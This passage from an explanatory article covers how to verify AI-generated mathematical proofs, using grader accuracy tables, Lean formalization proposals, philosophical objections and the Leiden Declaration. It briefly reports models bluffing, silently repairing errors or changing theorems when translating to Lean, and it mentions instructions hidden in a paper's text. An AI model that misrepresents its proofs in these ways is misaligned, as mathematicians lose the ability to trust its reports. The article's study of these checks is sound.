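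Model graders can take over some of this work. Sorani and colleagues had Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna grade the submissions, once without help and once with an automatic report on the code and AI-written summaries of the prose and code. The paper gives false acceptances as a share of all verdicts. Since 83 of the 137 prose proofs were incomplete or wrong, we can convert these figures into the share of flawed proofs that were accepted.

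| | Without help | With reports and summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or wrong prose proofs accepted | 12% | 8% |
| Correct prose proofs rejected | 28% | 36% |
| Share of accepted prose proofs that were correct | 80% | 84% |
| Incomplete or wrong code accepted | 30% | 15% |

The help made the graders stricter about prose, but no more accurate overall. They were worse at judging code than prose. Without help, they agreed with the human verdicts on 54% of the pieces of code, the same rate they would have reached by calling every piece "partial". So even a million lines of code can't replace prose unless Lean accepts a complete proof of the right statement.

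These figures may overstate the graders' accuracy. The human reviewers used AI summaries and consulted an OpenAI model about doubtful steps, so the people and the models may have missed some of the same errors. Even if the figures are right, about one in six accepted proofs was incomplete or wrong. The graders are accurate enough to decide which proofs an expert should read first, but not which theorems to rely on.

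### The argument for demanding a formal proof

The strongest argument against grading natural-language proofs is that the reasons people have for trusting each other's proofs don't extend to language models. Riehl told Science Friday that mathematicians have a strong norm against posting a proof they don't believe. In the discussion on Buzzard's thread, Riehl adds that the author of a human proof can often supply a missing argument, and that the theorem is often true even when the written proof contains a mistake. Language models can also produce papers faster than anybody can read them, while Lean can check as many as arrive.

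Riehl reports an argument that goes further: if an AI system writes a proof in ordinary language that is beyond human understanding, mathematicians should throw it "in the garbage" and ask for a formalized one. A natural-language proof has to persuade a competent reader, and here there isn't one, so better graders or more funding for referees wouldn't help. Tao told Live Science that forcing AI systems to produce formally verified output "in principle, solves most of the problem" of convincing but wrong proofs.

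Riehl doesn't want to abolish prose, but proposes that an AI-written text should count as a proof only if it comes with a formalization of every definition, theorem and proof, the proof assistant accepts that formalization, and expert referees have vetted both the text and the formalization. This would guard against false citations, like the one in ChatGPT's solution to Guth's problem, and formal statements that don't match the paper.

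Other participants in the thread point out practical problems with the norm. Jason Rute asks about an author who got a short proof from a model but understands it completely. Formalizing such a proof, together with its background, would be a demanding requirement in many fields. Timothy Chow argues that there is no clean line between human and AI proofs, and that strict rules for AI proofs alone would reward lying. An author who admits to using a model might face months of work that a less honest colleague avoids. Rute had already met a doctoral student who got a key thesis idea from a language model and didn't want to admit it.

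Demanding formal proofs could also encourage people to prove unimportant results. In *Emily Riehl, proof validation of AI-generated math* (Blanchard, 2025), a separate online discussion, John Baez predicts that if universities and journals value formal proofs highly, people will generate many rigorous proofs of boring results. Kevin Carlson adds that it is much harder to verify that a result is important than that it is correct.

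These objections matter most for short proofs. Riehl is right that grading prose doesn't help with a long proof that nobody can follow, and mathematicians shouldn't treat such a theorem as established without a formal proof. Requiring a formal proof mostly adds work when the result is a one-page lemma that an expert can read in an afternoon. Riehl accepts that a simple lemma may need only prose, but asks why authors wouldn't formalize it if it is so simple. As formalization takes less work, authors have less reason to skip it.

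### Philosophers who distrust both kinds of check

Tanswell and Berg argue in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* that neither human nor computer checking can give an AI proof what they call proper mathematical justification, which is a higher standard than good evidence. For example, a composite number has at most a one-in-four chance of passing each round of the Miller–Rabin primality test, so its chance of passing twenty independent rounds is below one in a trillion. A published proof may be more likely to contain an error, but mathematicians still don't call the test a proof.

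Tanswell and Berg base their argument for putting AI proofs in the same class on Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein. Kripke imagined a function called "quus", which agrees with addition until the numbers are larger than any that people have added, and then gives other answers. Every sum that a model has got right fits quus as well as it fits addition, so a good record can't show that the model uses our concepts. People also learn from finitely many examples, but they share a biology and a culture, and long experience shows that they nearly always extend the examples in the same way. Tanswell and Berg think we have no such assurance about language models, whose mistakes can be strange.

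They object that having a person check the proof creates a "reverse centaur", the writer Cory Doctorow's term for an arrangement in which a machine does the thinking and a person watches for errors. People are bad at watching for rare mistakes. Like Pixton, they think an AI proof may go wrong anywhere, and they add that as models improve, the remaining errors get rarer and harder to stay alert for.

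They also don't think Lean solves the problem, because a language model has to translate the prose first. If Lean rejects the translation, the error may be in the translation rather than the proof. If Lean accepts it, the model may have changed the theorem, made it trivial or added an assumption. Someone might also hide instructions to the model in the text of a paper. A person would therefore have to check the formal version, which may be no easier than checking the prose.

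This is a good argument against treating a successful Lean run as a check of the original text, since the model may silently repair an error, as GPT-6 Astra did with the false factorization. It is a weaker argument against trusting the theorem itself. If a person reads the formal statement and Lean accepts a proof of it, it doesn't matter how well the model understood the concepts or translated the prose. The formal statement can be hard to read, as with Yang–Mills, but the Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state.

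Their case against human checking also depends on how often readers miss errors in AI proofs, since they accept that a proof's origin wouldn't matter if people could check it as they check a human one. Researchers can measure that rate, and better tools might lower it. Whether the errors are strange is also open to dispute, since Litt finds that models bluff in much the same way as students and professionals do. A formal proof that nobody understands doesn't provide the insight that a good proof does, which is a reason to want a readable proof as well.

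### What mathematicians ask of authors

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* divides the work in much the same way. Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026) published it on 2 June after a conference at Leiden University and eight months of drafting. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. The sixteen members of the working group warn that AI can produce unreliable arguments that are hard to tell from correct proofs, and that a mistranslated formalization can also be hard to tell from a correct one.

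They ask authors to disclose their tools in a separate section of each paper, give precise references, and provide formal proofs "where feasible and appropriate". Human authors remain entirely responsible for correct arguments and complete citations. They should search actively for the sources of an AI-generated idea and say so in the paper if they can't find them. An author who submitted one of the June solutions that reused the diagram labels from Schwartz's paper without citing it would be at fault, even if the model had left out the citation.

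The working group asks mathematical societies to take the lead on rules for publishing and reviewing, rather than addressing journals in a separate section of its recommendations. These rules might require a human description of the central arguments that an automated tool produced, formal verification when appropriate, or an outside review before submission. The group also asks societies to insist on peer-reviewed publication, because a press release or blog post can't replace it.

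The declaration is milder than Riehl's norm, because an author can comply without writing any Lean and the phrase "where feasible" lets each field decide what to expect. The European Mathematical Society's executive committee decided in August not to endorse the declaration. EMS's *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) explains that the committee called it a valuable contribution but wanted more attention to the opportunities AI may create.

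### Which check suits which purpose

The choice between prose and Lean depends on which mistakes would do the most harm.

| Purpose | Main check | Useful addition |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding a model during training | Lean, on statements the model can't change | A model grader for the prose, with people checking samples |
| Benchmarking written proofs | Experts grading the prose | A separate score for formal proofs |
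| Publishing a theorem | A formal proof where feasible, with referees reading the statement and the paper | Lean for the most delicate step when a full formal proof is out of reach |

Training with a grader that accepts 8% of wrong proofs would reward the model for those proofs. Lean is much less likely to accept a wrong proof, and it can also identify the line that failed. But a model trained only on Lean gets no practice writing for people, so developers who want good prose still need a grader for it.

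False acceptances do limited damage in a benchmark, because one wrong proof that gets through raises the score slightly and nobody builds on it. False rejections can matter more. If a system correctly proves 60 problems out of 100, the three graders in the Ramanujan Challenge, working with summaries, would accept about 39 of the 60 correct proofs and 3 of the 40 wrong ones, for a score of about 42. Expert judges are worth their cost here because there are few problems and the setters already know a proof. Lean can't replace those judges if the benchmark is meant to predict what users of a chatbot will receive.

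A published theorem may support other people's work for decades, so accepting an incorrect proof does far more harm. The paper also has to explain the proof and credit its sources, so both checks are worth doing here. Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, suggested on Buzzard's thread a way to limit the referee's share of the formal work. One short file would state the main theorem using only Mathlib, and a second would contain only its proof, which could draw on any amount of other code. A referee would have to read the first file closely and could rely on Lean to check the rest.

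That works only if Mathlib already has the definitions. For fields where it doesn't, Tao suggests formalizing one intricate part of the argument and assuming the preparatory lemmas, which the paper would justify in the ordinary way. Riehl agrees that this often makes sense, and thinks that moving the most delicate arguments into Lean could let the author focus the prose on the main ideas. The referee would still have to check the assumed lemmas, including whether the papers cited for them contain what the author says they do.
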